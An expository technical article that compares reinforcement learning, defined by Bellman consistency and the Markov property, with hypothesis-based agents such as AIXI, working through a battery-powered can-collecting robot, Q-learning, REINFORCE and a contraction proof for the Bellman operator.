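# Bellman consistency and the Markov assumption as constraints on reinforcement learning, compared with agents that reason over hypotheses

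## Background: histories, states, values and hypotheses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by acting. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning through two conditions. The Bellman equation relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that follow it. The Markov assumption is that the present situation contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

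A smaller research tradition, universal artificial intelligence, also studies agents that maximise reward, but describes them as holding hypotheses about the world, assigning each a degree of belief, revising those beliefs by a rule, and planning with them. Its best-known agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Exact definitions matter a good deal in deciding whether the two textbook conditions, Bellman consistency and the Markov assumption, are enough to characterise reinforcement learning, and how its agents relate to agents like AIXI.

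### The loop of agent and environment

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a policy $\pi$ maps a history to probabilities for the next action, and an environment $\nu$ maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next percept.

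*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the computation of its reward, even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

The same chapter gives a small example. A robot collects empty cans in an office and runs on a battery that is either high or low. At each step it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also go home to recharge. A search that starts on high leaves the battery high with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise runs it down to low. A search that starts on low leaves the battery low with probability $\beta$ and otherwise drains it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The reward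 for each can is 1.

This robot's decisions depend only on the battery reading, so that reading is its state. An agent's state is the summary of its history that it uses to make predictions and choices. In practice, an agent can hardly avoid using a summary, because its history gets longer at every step and so never occurs twice.

What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, usually a discounted sum of rewards:

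$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. Kim and Lee multiply the whole sum by $1-\gamma$ so that returns stay between 0 and 1, while Hutter's formula for AIXI has no discounting and adds up the rewards until a fixed final step. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but using a fixed final step can.

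Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is the idea that maximising expected cumulative reward captures all of what people mean by goals and purposes. Whoever writes the reward must therefore make sure that maximising it achieves the intended goal. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

### The Markov property

A state has the Markov property if, given the current state and action, earlier history tells nothing more about the next state and reward. With $s_t$ for the state that summarises $h_{<t}$, the condition is

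$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment with states, actions and rewards that satisfies the Markov property. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of moving to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor.

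Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not as a claim that the world has no memory. If the robot's motor stays warm after a search, and a warm motor drains the battery faster, then the battery reading alone is no longer Markov, because it also matters whether the robot searched on the previous step. Adding that fact to the state restores the property. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implements AIXI and related agents in software, Aslanides (2016) points out that if an environment depends on its earlier states, including enough of them in the state makes it Markov again. This makes the state larger, and in the limiting case the state is the complete history.

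### Values and the Bellman equation

The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows policy $\pi$. The first reward comes at once and the rest comes from the next state, so the value has to satisfy the Bellman equation for that policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

For the best policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average:

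$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big].$$

The expression inside the last pair of brackets is the optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ now and behaving optimally afterwards. Choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state gives an optimal policy, a standard fact that *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) includes in its preliminaries.

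With numbers for the can-collecting robot, the equations are easy to solve by hand. Let $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = \tfrac12$, and let a search yield 2.5 cans on average (unless the battery goes flat) and a wait 0.5. Consider the policy of searching on high and recharging on low. Its Bellman equations are

$$V(\text{high}) = 2.5 + \tfrac12\big[\tfrac12 V(\text{high}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{low})\big], \qquad V(\text{low}) = 0 + \tfrac12 V(\text{high}),$$

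and the solution is 4 for high and 2 for low. To find out whether any policy does better, try each alternative action for one step. Waiting on high gives $0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2.5$, which is less than 4. On low, waiting gives 1.5 and searching 1.25, both less than 2. No alternative helps, so 4 and 2 also solve the equation for the best policy.

A robot that always waits has a value of 1 in both states, since $0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$. This value satisfies the Bellman equation for the waiting policy, even though the policy is a poor one. It therefore matters which of the two equations "the Bellman equation" refers to.

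Bellman consistency is the property that an agent's value estimates solve the Bellman equation, or that its learning rule converges to a solution. The definition includes convergence because a learner that doesn't know $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can't compute the values as above. It can still act, observe the reward and the next state, and move its estimate for the previous state a little towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the new state. The economics survey describes reinforcement learning as learning from interaction rather than from a fully specified model.

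The Bellman equation and the Markov property are separate conditions, though they often appear together. Kim and Lee write the equation with whole histories in place of states, and in that form it needs no Markov assumption.

### Hypotheses, priors and the mixture environment

Suppose now that the robot does not know the condition of its battery. The learner just described has no explicit opinion on the matter; it only has values that drift up or down. A hypothesis-based agent has an explicit opinion. It holds a class $\mathcal{M}$ of hypotheses, each of them a complete candidate account of how the environment responds to actions, and gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$. The weights before any experience are the prior. After each percept the agent revises them by Bayes' rule:

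$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}.$$

The revised weights are the posterior. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the class did on average, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The average itself, $\xi$, is the mixture environment:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t).$$

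Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses that differ only in $\alpha$, the probability that a search started with a high battery leaves it high. If the battery is fresh, $\alpha$ is 0.9, and if it is worn, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The robot starts with equal weights on the two hypotheses and searches twice. The first search leaves the battery high and the second leaves it low.

| Experience so far | Weight on "fresh" | Weight on "worn" | Mixture's probability that a search on high leaves the battery high |
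|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One search, battery still high | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| A second search, battery now low | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Each hypothesis is an MDP with the battery reading as its Markov state. The reading is not a Markov state for the mixture of the two, because the last column changes with experience even though the reading is high throughout.

As Aslanides points out, a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero under Bayes' rule, whatever the agent observes. Results about Bayesian agents therefore usually assume a grain of truth, meaning that the true hypothesis has non-zero weight in the agent's class.

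Like any other environment, the mixture $\xi$ takes histories and actions and gives probabilities of percepts, so the agent can plan in it. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under $\xi$. This calculation accounts for both earning reward and gaining information, since searching when the battery level is high brings in cans and also reveals something about the battery. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving this trade-off between exploring and exploiting implicitly, with no separate mechanism for exploration.

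### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that acts optimally for a mixture over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its action in cycle $k$ on one line. With $e_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$, and $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ for all the actions and percepts of cycles 1 to $m$, the line is:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

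The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It takes $q$ and a sequence of actions and outputs a sequence of observations and rewards. The prior weight of $q$ is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight.

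The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, given the actions $a_{1:m}$, print exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$. The agent has already received the first $k-1$ percepts, so any program that does not reproduce them is eliminated. This elimination is all the learning that AIXI does, and it follows Bayes' rule. A deterministic program gives each percept a probability of 1 or 0, so each surviving program's posterior is proportional to its prior. The formula can omit the constant of proportionality because it is the same for every action the agent might take.

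The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$, when the agent's life ends. Each sum over a percept averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the earlier percepts, as a chess player looks ahead through moves and replies. The $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the action to take now. In the next cycle the agent repeats the calculation with one more percept in its history.

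A noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it needs no separate treatment. Other authors instead put the probabilities inside the hypotheses. Aslanides gives each computable environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The formal hypothesis class in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is slightly wider because it includes environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if those probabilities add up to less than one. Aslanides considers this difference a minor technicality.

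No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter calls it limit-computable, meaning a program can approach the right action by successive approximations, but we can never be certain that it has reached it. He presents AIXI more as a theory or formal definition than as an algorithm.

### Where the two traditions come from

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s for making decisions in sequence. Its central step, shown in the robot example, replaces a problem about a whole future with an equation relating one step to the next. The method assumes the probabilities are known. Later researchers, including Christopher Watkins in 1989, built learners that estimate values directly from experience. This approach is called model-free because it learns values or policies without a model that predicts observations. Kim and Lee describe it as the dominant approach in practical reinforcement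 learning.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a theory of prediction in which the prior probability of a sequence is the probability that a universal computer prints it when coin flips supply the program. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance, so simple sequences get more probability. Hutter (2003) added actions to this theory in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. His main idea was to take the Bellman equations, with complete histories as states, and replace the unknown true distribution with a generalised form of Solomonoff's. Reinforcement learning and agents that reason over hypotheses therefore both draw on Bellman's work, but only reinforcement learning makes the Markov assumption, since Hutter assumes only that a computable distribution generates the environment.

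### Three meanings of "sufficient"

de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, treat reinforcement learning and AIXI as two architectures. An architecture specifies an agent's parts, their connections, its kinds of knowledge and a set of constraints, and leaves the algorithm open. On their account a reinforcement learner and a fully Bayesian agent may have similar parts and still differ in their constraints: Bellman consistency for the values of one, Bayesian coherence for the beliefs of the other. Their complete lists are longer, but Bellman consistency and the Markov property are the two that people usually have in mind when they describe reinforcement learning. Whether those two are sufficient depends on what they are supposed to be sufficient for.

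These constraints might be sufficient as a definition, in which case all reinforcement learners satisfy them and nothing else does. One possible counterexample is a program that computes the robot's values from a known table of probabilities. Its values are Bellman-consistent in a Markov environment, but it learns nothing from experience. Another is a reinforcement learner that adjusts its policy directly from rewards. It is harder to say whether this system satisfies the constraints, because it stores no values. How serious either case is depends on the exact wording of the constraints.

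Someone else might want a guarantee of good behaviour, which requires a theorem that any agent meeting the conditions does well. Doing well could mean that the agent's estimates become correct, that its policy eventually earns close to the most reward possible, or that it loses little reward along the way. An agent can have correct estimates and still earn much less than it could. The robot that always waits, for example, has exactly correct values of 1 where 4 was available. Bellman consistency concerns the agent's own estimates, whereas the Markov property concerns how well the state fits the environment, so an agent with a fixed state cannot bring it about by learning better values.

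To be useful for comparison, the conditions would have to describe an agent well enough to show how it resembles or differs from agents of another kind, such as AIXI. They could do this without guaranteeing that either agent performs well, and even a perfect definition of reinforcement learning could be of little use for comparison. AIXI's values also satisfy a Bellman equation, over histories, so comparing it with the can-collecting robot would also require describing what each agent treats as its state, which hypotheses, if any, it can consider, and how experience changes them.

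## Formal definitions: the constraints written down for each architecture

Testing whether Bellman consistency and the Markov property define reinforcement learning requires an exact definition. De los Riscos and colleagues give one as part of a framework that is also meant to cover AIXI and other architectures. They write it in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, but its content doesn't depend on that language.

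### Wiring, knowledge and constraints

An architecture in this framework has three layers. The wiring layer consists of the agent's components and what passes between them. The knowledge layer consists of what the agent stores and the operations that can change it. The constraint layer specifies which parts of the wiring can access which knowledge, and what conditions a concrete agent must meet to count as an instance of the architecture.

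An example with two doctors shows why wiring is not enough. Both see patients, prescribe treatments and observe the results in exactly the same way, but they reason differently, which starts to matter when a new disease arrives. One can conclude that what looked like a single disease is really two, and work out a new explanation for the second. The other has one explanation for everything and can only change the numbers in it, for example by lowering a treatment's success rate from 80% to 60%.

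For reinforcement learning, the wiring has three components:

$$\text{Policy}: S \times \Theta \to A, \qquad \text{EnvInteraction}: S \times A \to E, \qquad \text{Update}: \Theta \times E \to \Theta.$$

$S$ stands for states, $A$ for actions, $E$ for experiences and $\Theta$ for the agent's store of parameters. Policy maps the current state and the store to an action. EnvInteraction maps the state and the action to an experience, which includes the reward. Update maps the store and the experience to a new store. The knowledge layer contains only the store, the experience and one operation, which revises the store using the experience.

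For the can-collecting robot, the store could be a table of five numbers, two for a high battery (searching and waiting) and three for a low one (searching, waiting and recharging). Whatever the robot has learned about the office must be in those five numbers, because nothing else persists from one step to the next. de los Riscos and colleagues see this as a limitation, because such an agent cannot keep one piece of knowledge separate from another.

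AIXI's knowledge layer has four parts: a record of the history, a predictive kernel that gives the probability of the next percept, a set of hypotheses, and the belief weights on them. Only the record and the kernel connect directly to the wiring, presumably because the hypotheses and weights affect AIXI's actions only through its predictions.

### Four constraints on reinforcement learning

A thermostat that adjusts its own settings also has a policy, an interaction with its environment and an update, so de los Riscos and colleagues add four constraints to separate reinforcement learning from adaptive control in general.

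One constraint is that the stored knowledge can be read as a value function. It can be a function of states, a function of states and actions, or "any object encoding expected discounted cumulative return". The thermostat fails because its settings are not estimates of anything it will receive. A robot that stores only its estimates of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the rewards is a harder case, because these numbers determine the values but are not values themselves. The paper mentions model-based agents among those that could realise the architecture, so it seems to use "encoding" broadly.

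In its general formulation, Bellman consistency has three parts. First, there must be a Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$, which replaces each stored value with the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Second, the optimal values must be a fixed point of this operator, meaning that applying it leaves them unchanged. Finally, the agent's updates must lead towards such a fixed point. A robot that keeps a running average of the immediate reward from each action has a table of the right form, with one number per state and action, but those numbers leave out later rewards. When its battery is low, waiting gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and recharging gives none, so this robot would never recharge.

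This constraint is stricter in a worked example, where it is defined as the set of tables with $Q = \mathcal{B}Q$. Taken literally, that would exclude every learner that has not finished learning. The example's updates are then checked only for convergence to the set, which is the more sensible requirement.

The policy must also depend on the stored values, which excludes a robot that learns excellent values but chooses its actions by a fixed timetable. Formally, the requirement is only that $\text{Policy} = F(\text{values})$ for some function $F$. This excludes very little, because $F$ could be constant, which would allow the timetable, or it could select the action with the lowest value. The accompanying text excludes both cases with the further requirement that behaviour be "preferentially aligned" with expected reward, as when an agent usually takes the action with the highest value.

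This constraint matters even for a robot whose values are correct. The robot that always waits has a value of 1 in both states, which is right for its policy. If it also stored action values, then on a high battery the value of searching once and waiting ever after would be $2.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 3$, while the value of waiting would be 1. The robot would not be acting on these values if it still always waited.

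The last of the four constraints, the Markov property, is the only one that concerns EnvInteraction, which an agent doesn't control. The same program therefore satisfies the definition in an office where the battery reading is enough to predict what happens, but fails it in one where the motor's temperature also matters. This makes the definition awkward for classifying agents alone, though less so for classifying agents together with the problems they face.

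The paper lists more constraints than Bellman consistency and the Markov assumption. The first is debatable as an addition, because it mostly spells out that the system has values, which Bellman consistency already assumes. The link between values and policy does add something, because without it a system could satisfy both textbook conditions and never use what it had learned. An appendix also requires the values to be tied to the reward rather than being arbitrary numbers attached to states. The Bellman operator already contains the reward, so this requirement matters mainly for an agent that learns consistent values for the wrong signal.

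### Constraints on the types

De los Riscos and colleagues call a further group of constraints ontological. These constraints specify what kinds of things states, actions, observations and rewards are. A state may be an indivisible label or a combination of factors. The agent may observe the state itself or only something related to it. Actions may be discrete or continuous, and the reward may be one number or something more structured.

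Suppose the robot's state combines its battery level and its motor temperature, each with two settings. Treated as a single label, this state has four possible values, and with twenty such factors it would have about a million. If the robot treats the factors separately, it may be able to predict each from a few others, or build its value function as a sum of smaller ones. The transition rule and the value function must then use the same division into factors, so the choice of state type affects the wiring, the knowledge and the other constraints.

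For this reason, the paper describes ontological constraints as generating new architectures as well as selecting agents within an existing one. "Reinforcement learning" then names a family of architectures, whose members may be fully or partially observable, factored or unfactored, and so on. This flexibility is useful, but a claim about reinforcement learning needs to specify which member it concerns, because a theorem for a finite table of states may not apply to a robot with a camera.

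### Five restrictions on AIXI

de los Riscos and colleagues list five restrictions that separate AIXI from a generic Bayesian predictor. The hypotheses must form a universal class of computable or nearly computable environments. The prior must favour simple hypotheses in the manner of Solomonoff. The agent must update its weights to a posterior that fits the whole history, predict with the Bayesian mixture, and choose actions by the expected future reward under that mixture.

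Hutter's formula for AIXI already contains all five, each in an identifiable place.

| Restriction | Where it occurs in Hutter's formula | An agent it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Universal class | The sum runs over all programs $q$ for a universal machine $U$ | A robot that considers only a fresh and a worn battery |
| Simplicity prior | The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ | An agent that gives more weight to pleasant hypotheses than to short ones |
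| Posterior updating | The condition $U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}$ | An agent that gradually forgets old percepts |
| Bayesian mixture | The sum over the surviving programs | An agent that predicts with its single most probable hypothesis |
| Planning by expected reward | The alternating maxima and sums | An agent that predicts well and acts from habit |

In the battery example, after one search that leaves the battery high, the mixture gives a probability of 0.76 that another search will do the same, while the most probable hypothesis, a fresh battery, gives 0.9. A robot that predicts with only the most probable hypothesis is still a Bayesian learner in the sense that it updates its weights correctly, but it acts with more confidence than those weights justify.

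A robot with two hypotheses, as in the battery example, can meet three of the five restrictions on AIXI by updating with Bayes' rule, predicting with the mixture and planning with it. These three describe hypothesis-based agents more generally. The robot does not meet the other two, the universal class and the simplicity prior, which are specific to AIXI and make it universal.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven, however, because the framework has formal notation only for the reinforcement learning constraints. Each of these constraints pairs a part of the architecture with a property that part must have. The authors state the AIXI restrictions in ordinary prose and acknowledge that they have not yet turned them into constraints of this kind. They also postpone the formal constraints for the other two architectures, causal reinforcement learning and schema-based learning.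 A companion paper, *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026), describes its account of schema-based learning as a structural programme and not a finished formal system.

AIXI is defined more exactly than reinforcement learning. Its constraints come close to picking out a single agent, because Hutter's formula determines its action once someone has chosen the universal machine, the final step and a way to break ties. The constraints on reinforcement learning describe a large class of agents. They leave open the algorithm, the representation and how the policy uses values, and even the properties inside the formal notation are stated partly in prose, such as "can be read as a value function". The number of constraints in each list is therefore a poor guide to how demanding they are.

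### An agent that fits: Q-learning with a table

To test their definition, de los Riscos and colleagues take tabular Q-learning, the algorithm that Watkins introduced. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

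The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on what just happened.

Suppose the robot's entry for searching on a high battery is 3, which is also the highest entry for that state. It searches, finds three cans and still has a high battery. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the new estimate is $3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 4.5$, so $\delta$ is 1.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the entry rises to 3.15 and the other four don't change.

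Three of the four constraints hold by construction. The table is a value function, the policy takes the action with the highest entry, and the environment is assumed to be Markov. The fourth, Bellman consistency, depends on the known convergence of Q-learning "under standard assumptions". These include trying every action often enough, which a policy that always takes the highest entry may not do.

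There is one more condition, which applies to every architecture in the framework. The components in the wiring must carry out the operations in the knowledge layer. Write $R(\theta)$ for the table of values that one can read off from parameters $\theta$. The condition on Update is then

$$R\big(\text{Update}(\theta, e)\big) = \text{Upd}\big(R(\theta), e\big),$$

where Upd is the Q-learning rule for tables. In words, it should make no difference whether one updates the parameters and then reads off the table, or reads off the table and then updates that. For the tabular learner the parameters are the table, and the two sides are the same calculation. The authors call this a degenerate case, since it removes the distinction between an agent's parameters and its knowledge that the framework was meant to express.

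### Why a neural network fits only approximately

Tables are impractical for large problems, so many reinforcement learners use a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a value. Each update changes the network's parameters to reduce the temporal-difference error for one experience. This also changes the values of other states and actions, because the same parameters produce them. De los Riscos and colleagues accept that the equation above generally does not hold in this case.

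The size of the discrepancy is known to a first approximation. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out how an update changes the value of every state-action pair. For a single experience at $(s,a)$, their result amounts to

$$Q_{\theta'}(\bar s, \bar a) \approx Q_\theta(\bar s, \bar a) + \eta\, k_\theta(\bar s, \bar a, s, a)\,\delta.$$

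The factor $k_\theta$, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of two values with respect to the parameters. It measures how strongly a parameter change that raises one value also raises the other. For a table, $k_\theta$ is 1 between an entry and itself and 0 between different entries, which gives the ordinary Q-learning rule.

Suppose the robot repeats its successful search with a network instead of the table. If $k_\theta$ between searching with a high battery and searching with a low battery is 0.6, the value of searching with a low battery rises by $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.09$. It rises even though the robot has learned nothing about low batteries, and a search with a low battery may end with a rescue and a reward of −3.

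*Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) tracked the value of one action in one state during training and found that it typically changed even when that pair was not in the batch used for the update. This effect also lets a network generalise to states it has never visited. But *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one update can substantially change the value of a pair outside the data. In offline learning, an agent has only a fixed set of past experiences, so it cannot try the action to find out whether the change was right.

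de los Riscos and colleagues suggest weakening the condition. An agent would qualify if some operation in the knowledge layer explained what its update was doing, even if the two did not match exactly. They leave the formal version open, and it is not obvious how to write it. One difficulty is deciding how much of a mismatch to tolerate. If any amount is acceptable, the condition excludes nothing.

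Achiam and colleagues derived a possible threshold for a different purpose. They proved that when the kernel stays constant, as it does for a linear approximator, the expected updates bring the values steadily closer to the optimal ones if the step is small enough and the spillover is limited. When the agent visits all pairs equally often, the condition allows a total spillover from other pairs of at most $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ of a pair's effect on itself. At the robot's $\gamma = \tfrac12$ this limit is one third, so a spillover of 0.6 is too much. At the more typical $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about half of one per cent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they call it extremely restrictive. Using it as the threshold in a definition would probably exclude many networks that learn well.

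A deeper difficulty is that $k_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Two networks can output the same values for every state and action, have the same experience, and still end up with different values. No rule that works on the table of values alone could reproduce both updates, so replacing the Q-learning rule in the knowledge layer with a better one would not solve the problem.

The difficulty disappears in an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide. Earlier work on supervised learning had shown that the kernel of such a network stays constant during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends this result to reinforcement learning with changing batches of data and periodically revised targets, and derives a closed formula for how the values evolve. The analysis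 assumes a deterministic environment and holds each set of targets fixed while the network trains on it. With a constant kernel, the current values, the data and the targets determine how the values change, so the network exactly carries out an operation on values. That operation differs from the one de los Riscos and colleagues put in the knowledge layer, because it spreads each error across other states and actions. Real networks have finite width, so the result holds for them only approximately.

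We could also try to avoid the mismatch by treating the network's parameters as the agent's knowledge, since they encode a value function. Update and Upd would then be the same operation, as they are for the table, and the compatibility condition would hold trivially. But the Bellman operator would now have to map parameters to parameters. Applying it to a network's values can produce a function that no setting of the parameters represents, and Achiam and colleagues note that the network may not be able to represent even the optimal values. The mismatch would then reappear as a failure of Bellman consistency.

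### REINFORCE: a learner that stores no values

A neural Q-learner at least attempts to do what the definition asks. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, does something else. It stores the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$, acts for a while, adds up the return $G_t$ that followed each action, and then changes the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

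The gradient is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The higher the return, the larger the step in that direction, so actions that lead to more reward become more probable over many runs.

Suppose the robot's policy for a high battery has one parameter, $\theta$, and it searches with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it searches half the time. It searches once and the return is 4. The gradient of the log-probability of searching is 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter becomes $0.1 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and the probability of searching rises to about 55%.

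The number 0.2 does not estimate any reward. If learning goes well, the probability of searching approaches 1 and $\theta$ grows without limit, while the value of searching under the best policy stays at 4. The robot stores no values that the Bellman equation could constrain or that its policy could use, so it fails three of the four constraints. Yet REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and some methods for training language models also use no learned value function.

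The parameters determine the policy, and the policy and the environment together determine a value for every state. If that is enough for the parameters to encode expected return, then the thermostat's settings encode it too, because any way of behaving has a value once the environment and the reward are given. The constraint would then no longer exclude the adaptive controllers it was supposed to exclude. A narrower reading would count only what an agent can work out from the information it stores, without help from the environment. This would admit the robot that stores $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the rewards, and exclude REINFORCE and the thermostat. It would also admit a Bayesian agent with a model of the reward, because its hypotheses and weights determine the returns it expects.

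Many practical algorithms avoid the issue by combining the two approaches. An actor-critic method has a policy, the actor, and a value estimate, the critic, that helps evaluate the actor's choices. De los Riscos and colleagues count actor-critic agents among possible instances of their architecture, but they don't discuss REINFORCE in its pure form. They could treat it as belonging to a separate architecture, but then their definition of reinforcement learning would disagree with how nearly everyone in the field uses the term.

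### What a definition can establish

The definition also wrongly includes at least one system, the program discussed earlier that computes the robot's values from known probabilities. The program starts with a table of zeros and applies the Bellman operator repeatedly. After three rounds, the best values are about 3.63 for a high battery and 1.63 for a low one, and they continue towards 4 and 2. The program satisfies all four constraints: it has a table of values, converges to the Bellman solution, acts on its values and works in a Markov environment. Yet it learns nothing from experience, because its Update component discards the experience it receives at every step, which the architecture permits since agents may discard information.

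Requiring that updates depend on experience easily fixes that case. REINFORCE requires a larger change. One option is to replace the constraints on values with the condition that updates tend to increase expected return, which is possible in principle because the framework allows constraints about optimality. Bellman consistency would then characterise value-based methods, an important family within reinforcement learning, but would no longer be part of the definition of reinforcement learning.

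The two counterexamples show that the definition doesn't match existing usage. They don't show that it is false, because a definition is a decision about how to use a word. The mismatch matters if people apply the definition's consequences to everything they call reinforcement learning. For instance, a critic might find that agents with a single store of values forget old skills when they learn new ones. Extending that finding to REINFORCE would take a separate argument.

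A definition can also require that an agent perform well, but it cannot make the agent do so. The Bellman constraint partly imposes such a requirement because it includes convergence of the updates. Whether a particular neural Q-learner counts as a reinforcement learner then depends on a theorem that may not exist. Achiam and colleagues wrote in 2019 that deep Q-learning in its standard form had no known guarantee of convergence, when people were already using it in video games and robotics. Elsewhere in their framework, de los Riscos and colleagues keep such questions separate from whether an agent fits a definition. They credit an agent with a proven property only if there is an established theorem and evidence that the agent meets its assumptions. If they treated convergence the same way, a neural Q-learner could count as a reinforcement learner before its reliability was settled.

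## Theorems on the Bellman equation: when it fixes the right values

Solving the Bellman equation gives an agent good values only if the solution is the right one. Textbooks first treat the case of finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. In that case, the Bellman equation for the best policy has exactly one solution, and an agent that acts on it collects as much reward as any agent could. The proof is short and uses each assumption at an identifiable step.

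### The proof for finitely many states

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give the standard argument, which uses the Bellman operator for the best policy:

$$(\mathcal{B}V)(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big].$$

Writing $P(s' \mid s,a)$ uses the Markov property, because these probabilities can depend only on the current state and action. The maximum exists because there are finitely many actions.

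Take any two tables of values, $V$ and $W$, and let $\|V-W\|$ be the largest gap between them at any state. With finitely many states, this gap is a finite number. Now apply $\mathcal{B}$ to both tables. The average value of the next state differs between them by at most $\|V-W\|$, because the probabilities sum to 1. Discounting multiplies that difference by $\gamma$. Choosing the best action cannot make it larger, since two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference between the options. Therefore

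$$\|\mathcal{B}V - \mathcal{B}W\| \le \gamma\,\|V-W\|.$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the operator is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two tables by at least a fixed factor.

Suppose $V$ and $W$ both solve the equation. Applying $\mathcal{B}$ leaves both unchanged, so the gap between them stays the same. But the new gap must also be at most $\gamma$ times the old one. A finite gap can meet both conditions only if it is zero, so $V$ and $W$ are identical.

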